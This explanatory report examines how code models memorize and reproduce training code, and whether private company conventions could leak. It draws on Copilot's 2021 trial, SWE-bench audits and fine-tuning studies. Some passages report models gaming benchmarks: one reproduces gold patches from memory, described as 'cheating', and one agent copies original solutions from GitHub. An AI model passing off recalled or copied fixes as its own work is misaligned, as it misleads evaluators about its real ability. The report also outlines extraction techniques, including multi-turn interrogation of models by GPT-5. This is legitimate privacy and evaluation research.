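# Reproduction of private code and internal conventions by AI models trained on them

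## What it means for a model to reproduce the code it was trained on

A code model is a language model trained on large amounts of source code so that it can complete, write and repair programs. Products such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code run on such models. Much of the training code comes from public repositories (a repository is a project's files and the history of their changes), but companies also train models on their own private code. Models sometimes output pieces of both kinds of code. Researchers call the underlying effect memorization. Loosely, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) puts it, a model has memorized a sequence when training has led it to place "unusually high probability" on that sequence. "Unusually" is hard to define because a good model also places high probability on plenty of code it has never seen.

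### How training rewards what recurs

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model goes through a huge body of text and code and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. Training adjusts the model to minimize its cross-entropy loss, an objective described in *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field. At a single position, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

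Suppose a company has a storage library called `heronio`, and in its code the word `put` follows `heronio.` nine times out of ten. A model that gives `put` a probability of 0.001 incurs a loss of about 6.9 each time the word appears there, while a model that gives it 0.9 incurs about 0.1. Over many examples, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so training pushes the model to learn whatever recurs in a given context. The objective does not distinguish a rule of Python from one company's habit. A passage that occurs only once has a weaker effect, but *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that code models memorized some unique snippets as well as common material such as licence texts.

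Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as one company's repositories. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high score. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, took an existing model with about a trillion parameters, continued its pre-training on data dominated by code, and fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks. Cursor then ran reinforcement learning in copies of its own editing environment, with rewards for correct solutions and for coding style. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an equivalent stage in which the model edits files and runs commands to resolve real issues from GitHub, and the reward depends on unit tests, small programs that check whether the code works.

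Feedback from tests rewards habits that make the tests pass, whether or not those habits involve copying. If a company built the practice tasks from its own codebase, the habits would presumably include calling the company's libraries the way its tests require.

### What a private codebase holds

Algorithms are only part of what a company keeps in its repositories. An engineer on the first day of a new job would also come across:

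- Internal libraries, the packages that colleagues wrote for shared use, often as wrappers around some public tool. Their names appear in the import lines at the top of file after file.
- Launch scripts, which start a job on a cluster of machines and so have to name the cluster, the queue and the number of processors.
- Configuration files, which hold the settings that a program reads when it starts.
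- Logging calls. An obfuscated example that Cursor published from its internal test suite has, within one short loop, a constant for the maximum number of retries, a call that opens a tracing span (a timed record of one operation) and a warning in a fixed format.
- Storage paths, which show where data and results live and how the company divides them up.
- Hyperparameters, the settings of a training run.

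Academics routinely publish hyperparameters. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025) lists a learning rate of 0.00003, the Adafactor optimizer, batches of 24 or 25 examples, three passes over the data, and two to six Nvidia A100 processors depending on model size. A company would keep the same kind of numbers in a configuration file and might well regard them as secret.

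### Three grades of reproduction

Here is an invented function from the company with the `heronio` library. It saves the model's state every 750 steps of a training run, except in dry runs.

```python
def save_step(state, run, step):
    if step % 750 != 0 or run.dry:
        return None
    path = f"/vol/heron/{run.team}/{run.name}/ckpt-{step:07d}"
    return heronio.put(path, state, tries=4)
```

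**Verbatim memorization** means that a model trained on this function outputs it exactly or with trivial differences, such as an extra space or a missing comment. For example, given the first line, the model writes the other four unchanged.

**Functional memorization** means that the model outputs code that behaves like the original but is written differently, and that it would not have done so without seeing the original. For instance:

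```python
def save_step(state, run, step):
    due = step % 750 == 0
    if due and not run.dry:
        folder = "/".join(["/vol/heron", run.team, run.name])
        return heronio.put(folder + "/ckpt-" + str(step).zfill(7), state, tries=4)
```

A search for matching text would find little beyond the first line, yet both versions of the function save at the same steps, to the same place, with the same number of tries. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect by running two such functions on the same inputs and comparing what each returns, the files it writes, and the calls it makes to other libraries.

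**Shared convention** is looser. A convention is a recurring choice in a codebase: a wrapper library, a naming scheme, a directory layout. Suppose that someone asks the model for something else entirely, a function that exports a table of results, and doesn't say where the table should go. The model writes:

```python
def export_table(table, run):
    path = f"/vol/heron/{run.team}/{run.name}/table.csv"
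    return heronio.put(path, table.to_csv(), tries=4)
```

The training data need not contain a function like this. Where the request left choices open, the model used its defaults, which came from the company. A stranger who reads the output learns that the company has a storage library called `heronio`, that it files results by team and then by run, and that it tries each write four times. The output does not reveal the saving interval of 750 steps.

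The verbatim and functional grades correspond to categories in older research on code clones, which Meeus and colleagues draw on. That research distinguishes copies that differ only in spacing and comments, copies with renamed variables, copies with altered statements, and code that shares only its behaviour. Convention doesn't fit this scale because there is no single original to compare the output with. This makes it the hardest grade to measure, though it may also be the most likely to occur. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) notes that developers prefer conventional, familiar code because it is easier to understand and maintain. A given function might appear once in a company's repositories and the call to `heronio.put` ten thousand times, so the call has more weight in the training objective.

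### The extraction test and ordinary use

Most measurements concern verbatim text and use a definition from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). Suppose a string *s* comes directly after a string *p* of *k* tokens somewhere in a model's training data. Then *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model, given *p*, outputs *s* when it picks the most probable token at every step. With the invented function, *p* could be the first three lines and *s* the last two. In an extraction test, a researcher gives the model the true beginning of each of many training examples and checks whether it outputs the true ending. Carlini and colleagues used endings of 50 tokens, about 25 words.

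Two early measurements of copying by openly available code models date from 2023, two years after a first study of GitHub Copilot. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues found more than 40,000 distinct training snippets of six or more lines in 20,000 outputs from CodeParrot, a small Python model. Licence notices and import statements were the most common kinds. In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen prompted the 16-billion-parameter version of CodeGen with the true prefixes of samples that a smaller version had already completed from longer prompts. The larger model reproduced 47% of the samples.

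How much training data a model reproduces depends heavily on the prompt. Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of their test sequences from a 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. They chose a test set with many heavily repeated passages, so neither figure describes the training data as a whole. The prompt's wording also matters. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that the older model GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, but gave the first 799 when the prompt read "pi is 3.14159".

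In ordinary use, an outsider who asks for a function to save files doesn't know how the company's version begins, so the request doesn't include the true prefix. An engineer working in the company's repository routinely supplies true prefixes, but already has the code. An extraction test therefore shows what a model can be made to output under favourable conditions, and its rates don't apply to everyday requests.

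In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave chat models harmless prose tasks, such as writing a travel post or a tutorial, and searched for the output in a ten-terabyte collection of web text. For most models, between 8 and 15% of the output was in strings of 50 characters or more that also appeared online. Only about 2.5% of the texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Some of the 50-character matches are just common English, since stock phrases can be that long.

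Length probably matters so much because the chance that a model outputs a given string is the product of the chances of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If every token had a chance of 0.9, a 50-token string would appear in roughly one sample out of 200, and a three-token library name in almost three out of four. The 0.9 is illustrative, but any similar value would also make short conventions much more likely to appear than long copies.

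### Why a match alone proves little

A model can output a line from its training data without having memorized it, because programmers write the same loops, error checks and import lines over and over. *On the Naturalness of Software* showed that code is even more repetitive than natural language. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found that Java remains more repetitive than English after allowing for its stricter grammar, so programmers' habits are part of the explanation. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* reports that the makers of the CodeParrot dataset removed nearly 70% of their public Python code as duplicates.

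One remedy is to ignore short matches. Yang and colleagues counted only matches of at least six lines because statements like `a = 1` turn up everywhere. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show how much length matters in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They tested the model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 comparable passages from after its training cutoff, which it could not have memorized. With 10-token endings, the model completed 7.54% of the passages it had seen and 1.84% of those it had not, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. With 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so almost all of the apparent memorization was real.

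The other remedy is to use a reference model, a comparable model that has not trained on the code in question. If it produces the same output, the match is not evidence that the first model memorized the code. Carlini and colleagues ran their prompts through GPT-2, which had trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

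For code, the margin between the trained model and the reference can be much smaller. Meeus and colleagues used an earlier checkpoint of the same model as the reference, saved before the stage of training that contained the functions they were testing. On one set of Python functions, the fully trained model reproduced 1.6% almost word for word, and the earlier checkpoint reproduced 1.2%. Functions that only the later model reproduced made up 0.5% of the set. Without the reference, a researcher would have overstated the effect of that training stage about threefold. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since the later model had also trained on other new material and may simply have become better at programming.

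Private code makes part of this easier. A model that wasn't trained on the company's code has almost no chance of producing `heronio` or `/vol/heron`, so a single appearance of either is strong evidence. `tries=4` is weak evidence, because any programmer might pick four. For choices like this, it makes sense to compare frequencies by giving both models the same open request a few hundred times and checking whether the one trained on the company's code picks the company's option more often.

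A model can also memorize text that it is unlikely to reproduce for any user. Cooper and colleagues propose calling a passage extractable only if the model gives it a higher probability than comparable unseen text and would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts. By their measure, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 attempts per passage would produce only 12.3% of the book word for word.

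An AI lab's repositories hold the launch scripts, configuration files, storage paths and hyperparameters it uses to train its models. If the lab trained a model on those repositories and then offered it to the public for everyday programming, would the code the model wrote reveal how the lab's infrastructure and training runs are set up?

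## GitHub Copilot's first trial, and how often ordinary use produces copied code

The first measurement of copying in everyday programming dates from 2021, when nearly 300 employees were trying out GitHub Copilot in their daily work. At the time, Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next piece of code as a programmer typed. Albert Ziegler, a machine-learning engineer at GitHub, searched the trial's logs for suggestions that repeated training code and published the results as *GitHub Copilot: Parrot or Crow?*

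### 41 copied passages in 453,780 suggestions

Ziegler looked only at Python suggestions. The logs contained 453,780 of them, from 396 user weeks. A user week is a calendar week in which one person used Copilot on Python code.

A program first compared every suggestion with the training code as a sequence of "words", counting brackets and commas as words and ignoring spaces and line breaks. It kept any suggestion that shared a sequence of at least 60 words (about six average lines) with the training code. If the match ran back into code that the user had already typed, those words counted too.

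This left 473 suggestions, which Ziegler sorted by hand. Of these, 288 were near-repeats of another case, often because the user had typed a comment and Copilot had made much the same suggestion again. Another 144 were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, or code that almost everyone writes the same way. Ziegler called the remaining 41 "recitations".

That is about one recitation every ten user weeks (95% confidence interval: 7 to 13 weeks), or one in 11,000 suggestions (0.009%). Counting repeats, Ziegler estimated that 17% of everything the program caught was recitation, which comes to about 80 suggestions, or one in 5,600.

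### Common passages and near-empty files

All 41 passages occurred in at least 10 training files, and 35 occurred in more than 100. The most common was the GNU General Public License, which occurred more than 700,000 times in the training data and which Copilot suggested as the opening of an empty file. Training used each file only once, so Copilot was trained on a passage repeatedly only if many files contained it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues later found a similar link between how often code occurs in the training data and how often models output it.

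This suggests that a private function that exists in a single file is fairly safe in ordinary use. No such case appeared in 453,780 suggestions, so the true rate of long, exact copies from rare files was probably below one in 150,000. But current models are far larger than the 2021 model, and larger models tend to memorize more. When Meeus and colleagues compared two models trained on identical data, the smaller one memorized up to 50% less. Private code can also be repeated across many files. Engineers who start each new launch script by copying the last one would soon have dozens of near-identical scripts.

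Copying also clustered at the beginnings of files, where Copilot had little context. One recitation came almost directly from robotics coursework that existed online in several variations. Deeper in a file, the surrounding code is usually unique, and so were the suggestions. GitHub later reported the same pattern among Copilot's users, with almost no matches inside existing applications and far more in empty or nearly empty files.

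More context can also increase copying. Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, had GPT-4 write about 7,000 Java methods that already existed in public projects. When the prompt contained only a method's first line and description, at least one of five attempts closely resembled the original for 3.35% of the methods. The figure rose to 19.5% when the prompt also contained the rest of the original class (the block of code around the method). Some of the increase may not be copying, since the surrounding code also makes a method easier to guess, and the experiment had no reference model to separate the two effects. Still, context seems to reduce copying when it is new to the model and increase it when it comes from the training data. An outsider's own project would mostly be new to a model trained on a company's code.

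### What Ziegler's method could not detect

The 60-word threshold excludes conventions entirely. The whole invented function `save_step` has about 65 words by Ziegler's counting method, and the line `return heronio.put(path, state, tries=4)` has 13. Ziegler thought shorter matches would rarely be interesting, which is reasonable for public code but not for private code, where a single library name can reveal something private.

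The comparison also required an exact match. If Copilot copied 100 words but changed a variable name in the middle, neither half would reach the threshold. Exact matching is quick, which matters when searching billions of lines, and it leaves little doubt about what counts as a copy. But it gives only a minimum count, and nobody knows how many adapted copies the trial contained.

When sorting the cases by hand, Ziegler also set aside code that used the public library BeautifulSoup in the standard way to read a list from a Wikipedia page. Such code reveals nothing private. But if the model had been trained on one company's repositories, the standard way would be the company's own, and these cases would be evidence that the model reproduces internal conventions.

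The users were developers at GitHub and Microsoft, and some worked on Python only part of the time. Ziegler warned that people with other habits might get different results. Students and hobbyists, for example, probably start new files more often, so they might see more copying.

### Chat models on harmless requests

Aerni and colleagues found an 8 to 15% overlap between chat models' prose and web text. This figure is not comparable with Ziegler's 0.009%, because it includes matches as short as a line of code and the stock phrases that Ziegler would have excluded.

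To find out how much of the overlap was just normal phrasing, Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on texts that people had written for similar tasks. For short stories and plain-language explanations, the median human text had no overlap, while the medians for some models reached 7.5%. Film reviews were an exception, with a human average of over 7%, mainly because of plagiarism. Of 135 human reviews that overlapped almost completely with online text, 101 copied older reviews on the same site. When the models wrote news articles, the overlap was almost twice as high for events from before their training cutoff as for later ones, which also suggests memorization.

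None of the prompts asked for a program, but the models wrote some code when asked for tutorials. For most models, the longest match contained code. When asked to "Write a tutorial about setting up an Nginx server", Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 consecutive characters of an existing web server configuration file, including comments, encryption settings and the paths of two log files. This was the longest code match in the study, and the longest match of any kind was 1,170 characters from a Wikipedia article about black holes.

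The Nginx case is probably the closest public parallel to a leaked infrastructure file. The user gave only the tool's name, and none of the file's opening text. The file looks like the default that comes with Nginx on common Linux systems, so the training data must have contained many copies. A company's configuration file would appear far fewer times, and an outsider wouldn't know which name to ask for.

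Aerni and colleagues did not compare models with human programmers on code, and programmers also copy. GitHub cites research in which up to 11% of Java repositories contained code resembling answers on the help site Stack Overflow, mostly without credit.

### Agents that write whole programs

A rate of one in 11,000 suggestions matters more when a model writes more code. In *ProgramBench* (2026), coding agents rebuilt existing programs from their documentation and behaviour, and the more successful solutions had a median length of 1,173 lines. Ziegler didn't report how long the 2021 suggestions were. If they averaged one line, an agent run produces as much code as Copilot suggested to a typical user in a week, and at the 2021 rate about one run in nine would contain a recitation. If they averaged five lines, it would be one run in 47. At those rates, a company that starts a thousand runs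 a day would get between 20 and 110 copied passages. Agents also often start from nothing, and copying in 2021 clustered in that situation. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agents had written almost all of the code in a large proportion of the new projects it sampled.

Current models may copy more or less than the 2021 model. The best recent evidence comes from *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a Meta benchmark in which agents built 186 complete projects from written specifications without internet access. Each specification described a real public project, which the models might have seen in training. Ding and colleagues calculated what share of the 12-token sequences in each agent's code also appeared in the original project.

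| Model | Tasks with over 50% overlap | Tasks with over 75% overlap | Highest overlap on any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 | 13 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 10 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 8 | 98% |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 2 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 1 | 92% |
| Eight other models | 0 | 0 | 33% |

Twelve tokens is only about a line of code, so some overlap is inevitable. But all 13 models worked from the same specifications, and the three GPT models never exceeded 23%, so common boilerplate can't explain overlaps of 50% or more. The models with those overlaps probably recalled the original code. Copying was of limited use to the agents. The three models that copied most had success rates on high-overlap tasks between 0.6 percentage points lower and 9.6 points higher than on other tasks.

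These tasks fall somewhere between an extraction test and ordinary use. The agents received none of the original code, but each specification pointed to one particular project, which most everyday requests don't do.

In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied code more like an AI lab's own. Agents had to write and train machine-learning tools for biology, working offline from a published paper or just its abstract. For the two open-source tools, the researchers searched the agents' transcripts and code for signs of memorization, and they describe the evidence as moderate and varying by agent. The third tool was closed-source, but all four agents roughly matched its score on the chosen measure, so similar performance is weak evidence that a model has seen the original code.

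Nobody appears to have repeated Ziegler's study with current agents by searching logs of developers' everyday work for copied passages, so how often these agents copy code in ordinary use is unknown.

### Why a filter for public code misses private code

Copilot users have been able to block copied suggestions since June 2022. The original filter, described in GitHub's *Preview* (2022), blocked suggestions of 150 characters or more that matched public code, ignoring spaces. Its successor, code referencing, takes a suggestion with some of the code around it, about 150 characters, and looks for the same text in an index of all public repositories on GitHub. If it finds a match, Copilot discards the suggestion or shows it with a list of the repositories and their licences. According to GitHub's documentation, fewer than 1% of suggestions typically match. Copilot doesn't check suggestions that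 the user has edited, and the index can be several months old. Blocking isn't available for Copilot's coding agent, which only highlights matches in the session log, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026).

The index contains only code from public GitHub repositories, so a suggestion that passes the filter may still be a word-for-word copy of private code. For example, if a model wrote `heronio.put(path, state, tries=4)`, the filter would find no match.

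A lab could catch long, exact copies by indexing its own repositories and checking its model's output against them before users see it. To catch adapted copies, it would need a more tolerant search, such as the one described in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026). That system first picks the 100 most similar snippets from a database. It then reduces each snippet to a set of fingerprints, which are numbers calculated from overlapping runs of a few characters, and ranks the candidates by how many fingerprints they share with the query. Renaming a variable splits an exact match in two, but it changes only the fingerprints calculated from runs that include the variable's name.

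Gurioli and colleagues tested their system on 100,000 snippets, using queries with some variables renamed. They used a scale where 100% means the true source always came first. With 60-token queries, their system scored 89.6% and a search for exact text scored 44.3%. With 7-token queries, about the length of a short library call, their system scored 10.5% and the exact-text search scored 26.1%. To catch short private conventions, a lab would probably do better with a plain list of its internal names and paths.

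Gurioli and colleagues' method needs access to the training data, which an outsider wouldn't have. *CodeGenLink* (2025) instead searches the public web for the likely source of generated code, but private code isn't there. An outsider might suspect that a library name is private if a model keeps importing it and it appears nowhere online, but models also make up library names, and a web search can't distinguish an invented name from a private one.

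## Frontier models recalling project details while fixing bugs

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had recalled a single parameter name, but only because a popular bug-fixing benchmark contained some badly designed tests. A search for copied passages would miss recall of this kind.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks, most of them bug fixes, from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a problem someone reported on GitHub and a fix the project accepted. The model gets the text of the report (the issue) and the project's code as it stood just before the fix. It must write its own fix without seeing the original, known as the gold patch, or the tests that will grade its work. Some of those tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that everything else still works.

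Nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, a framework for building websites. Brand and Denain (2025) argued in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that models had probably seen the benchmark's projects in training and knew their architecture, style conventions and even particular issues.

Some of the tests also require details that are missing from the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. A model that passes has either guessed the name or already known it, which makes the task a poor measure of programming skill but useful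 for detecting memorization.

### GPT-5.2 and the `edit_only` parameter

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from Django, had tests that needed `edit_only`, a parameter that stops a set of web forms from creating new records. The task did not explicitly ask for a parameter of that name, but GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2." Django did introduce it in version 4.1. GPT-5.2 noted that it was working on a development version of Django 4.1 that might predate the parameter, and decided to add it.

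GPT-5.2 more likely recalled `edit_only` from Django's later code or release notes than guessed it. Its reasoning describes the option as already existing in a finished release and missing from the older code, which would be an odd way to describe a name it had just made up. A guess is still possible, because the name is a natural one for such an option and the code showed that the version was 4.1.

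GPT-5.2 used the recalled detail in an ordinary programming task, without being asked to recall anything. In Latent Space's podcast interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, Olivia Watkins and Mia Glaese of OpenAI said that this discovery prompted the wider investigation into what models had memorized about the benchmark.

This is still only one case, and OpenAI didn't report how many of the other 30 successes also involved recall. Some may have been good guesses. OpenAI noticed the recall in this case only because it could read the model's reasoning. In the finished code, `edit_only` would have looked like a sensible name any programmer might choose.

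### Signs of recall in finished fixes

Anthropic looked for memorization in finished fixes and described the results in its April 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. In one task, the model worked out, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the original fix, called the gold patch. Its final patch contained the gold patch's exact helper functions. If a model does this with private code, it may use a company's helper functions even when it doesn't need them.

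To find such cases, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the original and estimate the probability of memorization. Anthropic told the model to discount similarities that any competent programmer would produce. At Anthropic's reference setting, the model flagged 8 to 15% of the tasks in each of three benchmarks. The true rate of recall for any one model is probably lower, since Anthropic chose a setting that would catch doubtful cases and flagged a task if even one attempt by any model looked suspicious.

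The security company Endor Labs reported a higher figure in 2026. It gave 200 security-related coding tasks to Claude Fable 5 and concluded that the model had cheated on 38, almost always by reproducing a project's own fix from memory. The count comes from the vendor's own detection system, so it needs some caution, but it suggests that recall during bug fixing still happens in newer models.

Recall seems to help most with difficult tasks. When *BenchChecker* (2026) excluded tasks whose solutions the models had probably seen, the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified lost up to 11.8% of their success rate. On tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours, all ten lost more than 20%.

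### What deliberate questioning brought out

The rest of OpenAI's evidence comes from an attempt to make models reveal what they had memorized. OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and the chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task in the benchmark. For each task, GPT-5 had the ID, description, tests and gold patch, and 15 turns to draw out details. It could vary its instructions and questions, and write the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had emerged. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

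OpenAI published one example for each model:

- **GPT-5.2** received a task ID and part of an issue's title, which said that Django shouldn't query its database "when username is None". It named the correct file and method and wrote the two lines that the fix had added, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 placed the two lines too early in the method, where they could turn away users who log in with an email address instead of a username.
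- **Claude Opus 4.5** received a task ID and a short description of an issue in Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the file and method, then quoted a two-line comment and the four lines of code below it word for word. The fix had deleted these lines, so this was a memory of Astropy's older code.
- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the ID of a Django task. It gave the substance of the issue, both changed lines and their correct line numbers. The change replaced a `$` with `\Z` in two patterns for checking usernames.

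Like an extraction test, this questioning shows what the models had stored but doesn't measure how often they would reproduce it in normal work. GPT-5 was searching for a known target, and the IDs are public labels that each identify one particular fix.

### SWE-bench Pro and later audits

OpenAI also ran its questioning procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks from 11 projects. It found rarer and milder cases of contamination, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. Watkins told Latent Space that a couple of models might be "very lightly familiar" with one or two of the projects.

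The length of the fixes may explain part of this contrast. Brand and Denain found that the quickest fixes in SWE-bench Verified, about two-fifths of the benchmark, changed only five lines on average. Solutions in SWE-bench Pro often span several files. Longer fixes are less likely to be copied exactly, so the absence of exact copies is weak evidence that models don't remember the projects' function names or directory layouts. Two months later, Anthropic searched for partial signs of memorization and found some in SWE-bench Pro too.

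OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, but not because of memorization. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, mostly because of faulty tests or descriptions.

A patch can also match the original because the agent found the original online. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one frontier model copied original solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Without access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Their revised benchmark blocks internet access while the agent works, though they note that this can't prevent memorization during training. Lookup and memorization would be easier to tell apart with private code, since an outsider's agent has nowhere to download it from.

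Models may be less likely to closely copy an original patch when the request is changed. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), experts took real changes to public projects and wrote new, less specific requests for them. In the test-writing tasks, successful patches by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had similarity scores between 0.08 and 0.16 against the originals, where a copy would score close to 1. Everyday requests are also unlikely to repeat the wording of an old issue. But a patch with a low overall score could still contain a remembered name or two.

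### Why rewording a task may not expose a convention

In *Learned or Memorized?* (April 2026), Djiré, Barr and colleagues tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks, using a method that doesn't require knowing what the models were trained on. They assumed that small changes to the input would make a model perform much worse if it relied on memory, but not if it understood the task. They paraphrased written instructions or renamed more and more of the variables in code, and gave each version to the model three times. The sensitivity score was the largest drop in performance between one level of change and the next.

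Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs that researchers had long suspected models of memorizing, scored only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other bug-fixing benchmarks. CVEFixes, a collection of security fixes, scored below 0.1. Djiré and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had learned general patterns, but also suggested that training on many copies of the same material might let a model recognize it despite small changes. The study didn't include SWE-bench or the frontier models that OpenAI questioned, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the `edit_only` case.

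The second explanation matters for private conventions. A model trained on `heronio.put` in thousands of slightly different settings would probably keep using it however someone phrased the request, so it would get a low sensitivity score. Comparing the model with a reference model would be a better test.

### How much carries over to private code

Unlike code in a private repository, the code of Django and Astropy circulates very widely. People copy it into other projects and discuss it in tutorials, and the benchmark has spread the fixes further.

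*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gives some idea of how much the extra exposure matters. In one experiment, models were given a project's name and an issue's text, but no code, and had to name the file that needed changing. The figures below for o3 cover only issues that didn't mention a file path or import statement. In another, models saw the file with the affected functions removed and had to write those functions. The figures for Claude Opus 4 show how many of its five-token sequences matched the originals.

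| Source of the tasks | o3 named the right file | Claude Opus 4's overlap with the original functions |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 34.9% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 63% | 28.7% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 50% | 18.2% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 47% | 13.9% |

Within the same projects, overlap with the original functions was almost twice as high for the famous tasks as for the newer ones. Exact recall of a fix therefore seems to depend heavily on how widely the fix has circulated. Most private fixes would presumably be closer to the bottom of the table, or below it.

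Knowledge of a project's layout declined less. Without seeing any code, o3 named the right file for about half of the less famous issues. Some of these answers are sensible guesses, since file names tend to describe their contents, but Liang and colleagues had no reference model to measure how many. On an internal benchmark of 11 C# projects, o3 was right only 18% of the time, although the different programming language makes the comparison rough.

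A model can also learn a private convention with less outside publicity than it would need to learn a private fix. A new parameter in a company's library would recur in the library's tests, its documentation and every program that uses the parameter, so a model trained on the repository could learn a name like `edit_only` even if no one outside the company had written about it. This is an inference from how training works, and the Django case can't confirm it, because `edit_only` appeared both in the project's own repository and in outside writing.

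The bigger difference is that GPT-5.2 had Django's own code in its context when it recalled a detail from a later version. With private code, normally only the company's own engineers could give a model that kind of cue.

Open-source releases could be an exception. Suppose the invented company had published an early version of `heronio` and kept developing it in private. An outsider who asked the model to add a feature to the public version would give it much the same cue that GPT-5.2 got from Django's old code. The model might then add a parameter that exists only in the company's private version, and the outsider would probably assume the model came up with it.

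## A model fine-tuned on unfamiliar Java code, and how much could be recovered

Django is too famous to show what a model would retain from private code. Public code that is new to the model is a better substitute, because researchers can test the model before and after training on it. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi fine-tuned each version of StarCoder2, an open code model with 3, 7 or 15 billion parameters, on 20,000 Java files. They had screened the files against StarCoder2's pre-training data, so the files were about as unfamiliar to the models as a company's repositories would be.

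After three passes over the files, Salerno and colleagues ran an extraction test with endings of 50 tokens, roughly four lines of code.

### Repetition, prompt length and model size

Given the first 100 tokens, the fine-tuned models completed 58 to 63% of the passages that occurred more than three times in the files. The same models completed 25 to 30% before fine-tuning, so a little under half of the successes needed no memory of these files. Much of that baseline probably comes from licence headers and boilerplate that also appear in other people's code, which screening out familiar files doesn't remove. The models could complete about a third of the repeated passages only because of the fine-tuning.

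The fine-tuned models completed 80 to 89% when given a 250-token beginning, about 20 lines. Some of this rise is probably because a longer beginning makes the rest easier for any model to guess. It also helps the model distinguish between passages that start the same way.

The fine-tuned models were much less likely to reproduce passages that occurred only once, completing 5 to 7.5% of them, and some of those completions may have been good guesses. In its trial, Copilot reproduced no passage that appeared in fewer than ten files, but its users weren't typing in the true beginnings of training files.

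Repeated passages also tend to be simpler than unique ones, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from repetition. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall found that code models were more likely to memorize both frequent snippets and snippets that compress well.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *PrivCode*, isolated the effect of repetition by planting invented details in training data a chosen number of times. The five kinds of detail included an email address, a password and an IP address. The researchers then gave the trained models programming tasks from a test set and counted how many of the five kinds appeared in the answers.

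| Model | 5 copies | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 15% | 65% | 75% |

Most of the increase came between five and ten copies, which is not many for a company whose engineers reuse old scripts. A smaller model trained on the original data, and the four larger models in the table trained instead on code that the smaller model wrote. Replacing private code with a model's imitation of it is therefore not enough to remove details that were repeated in the original.

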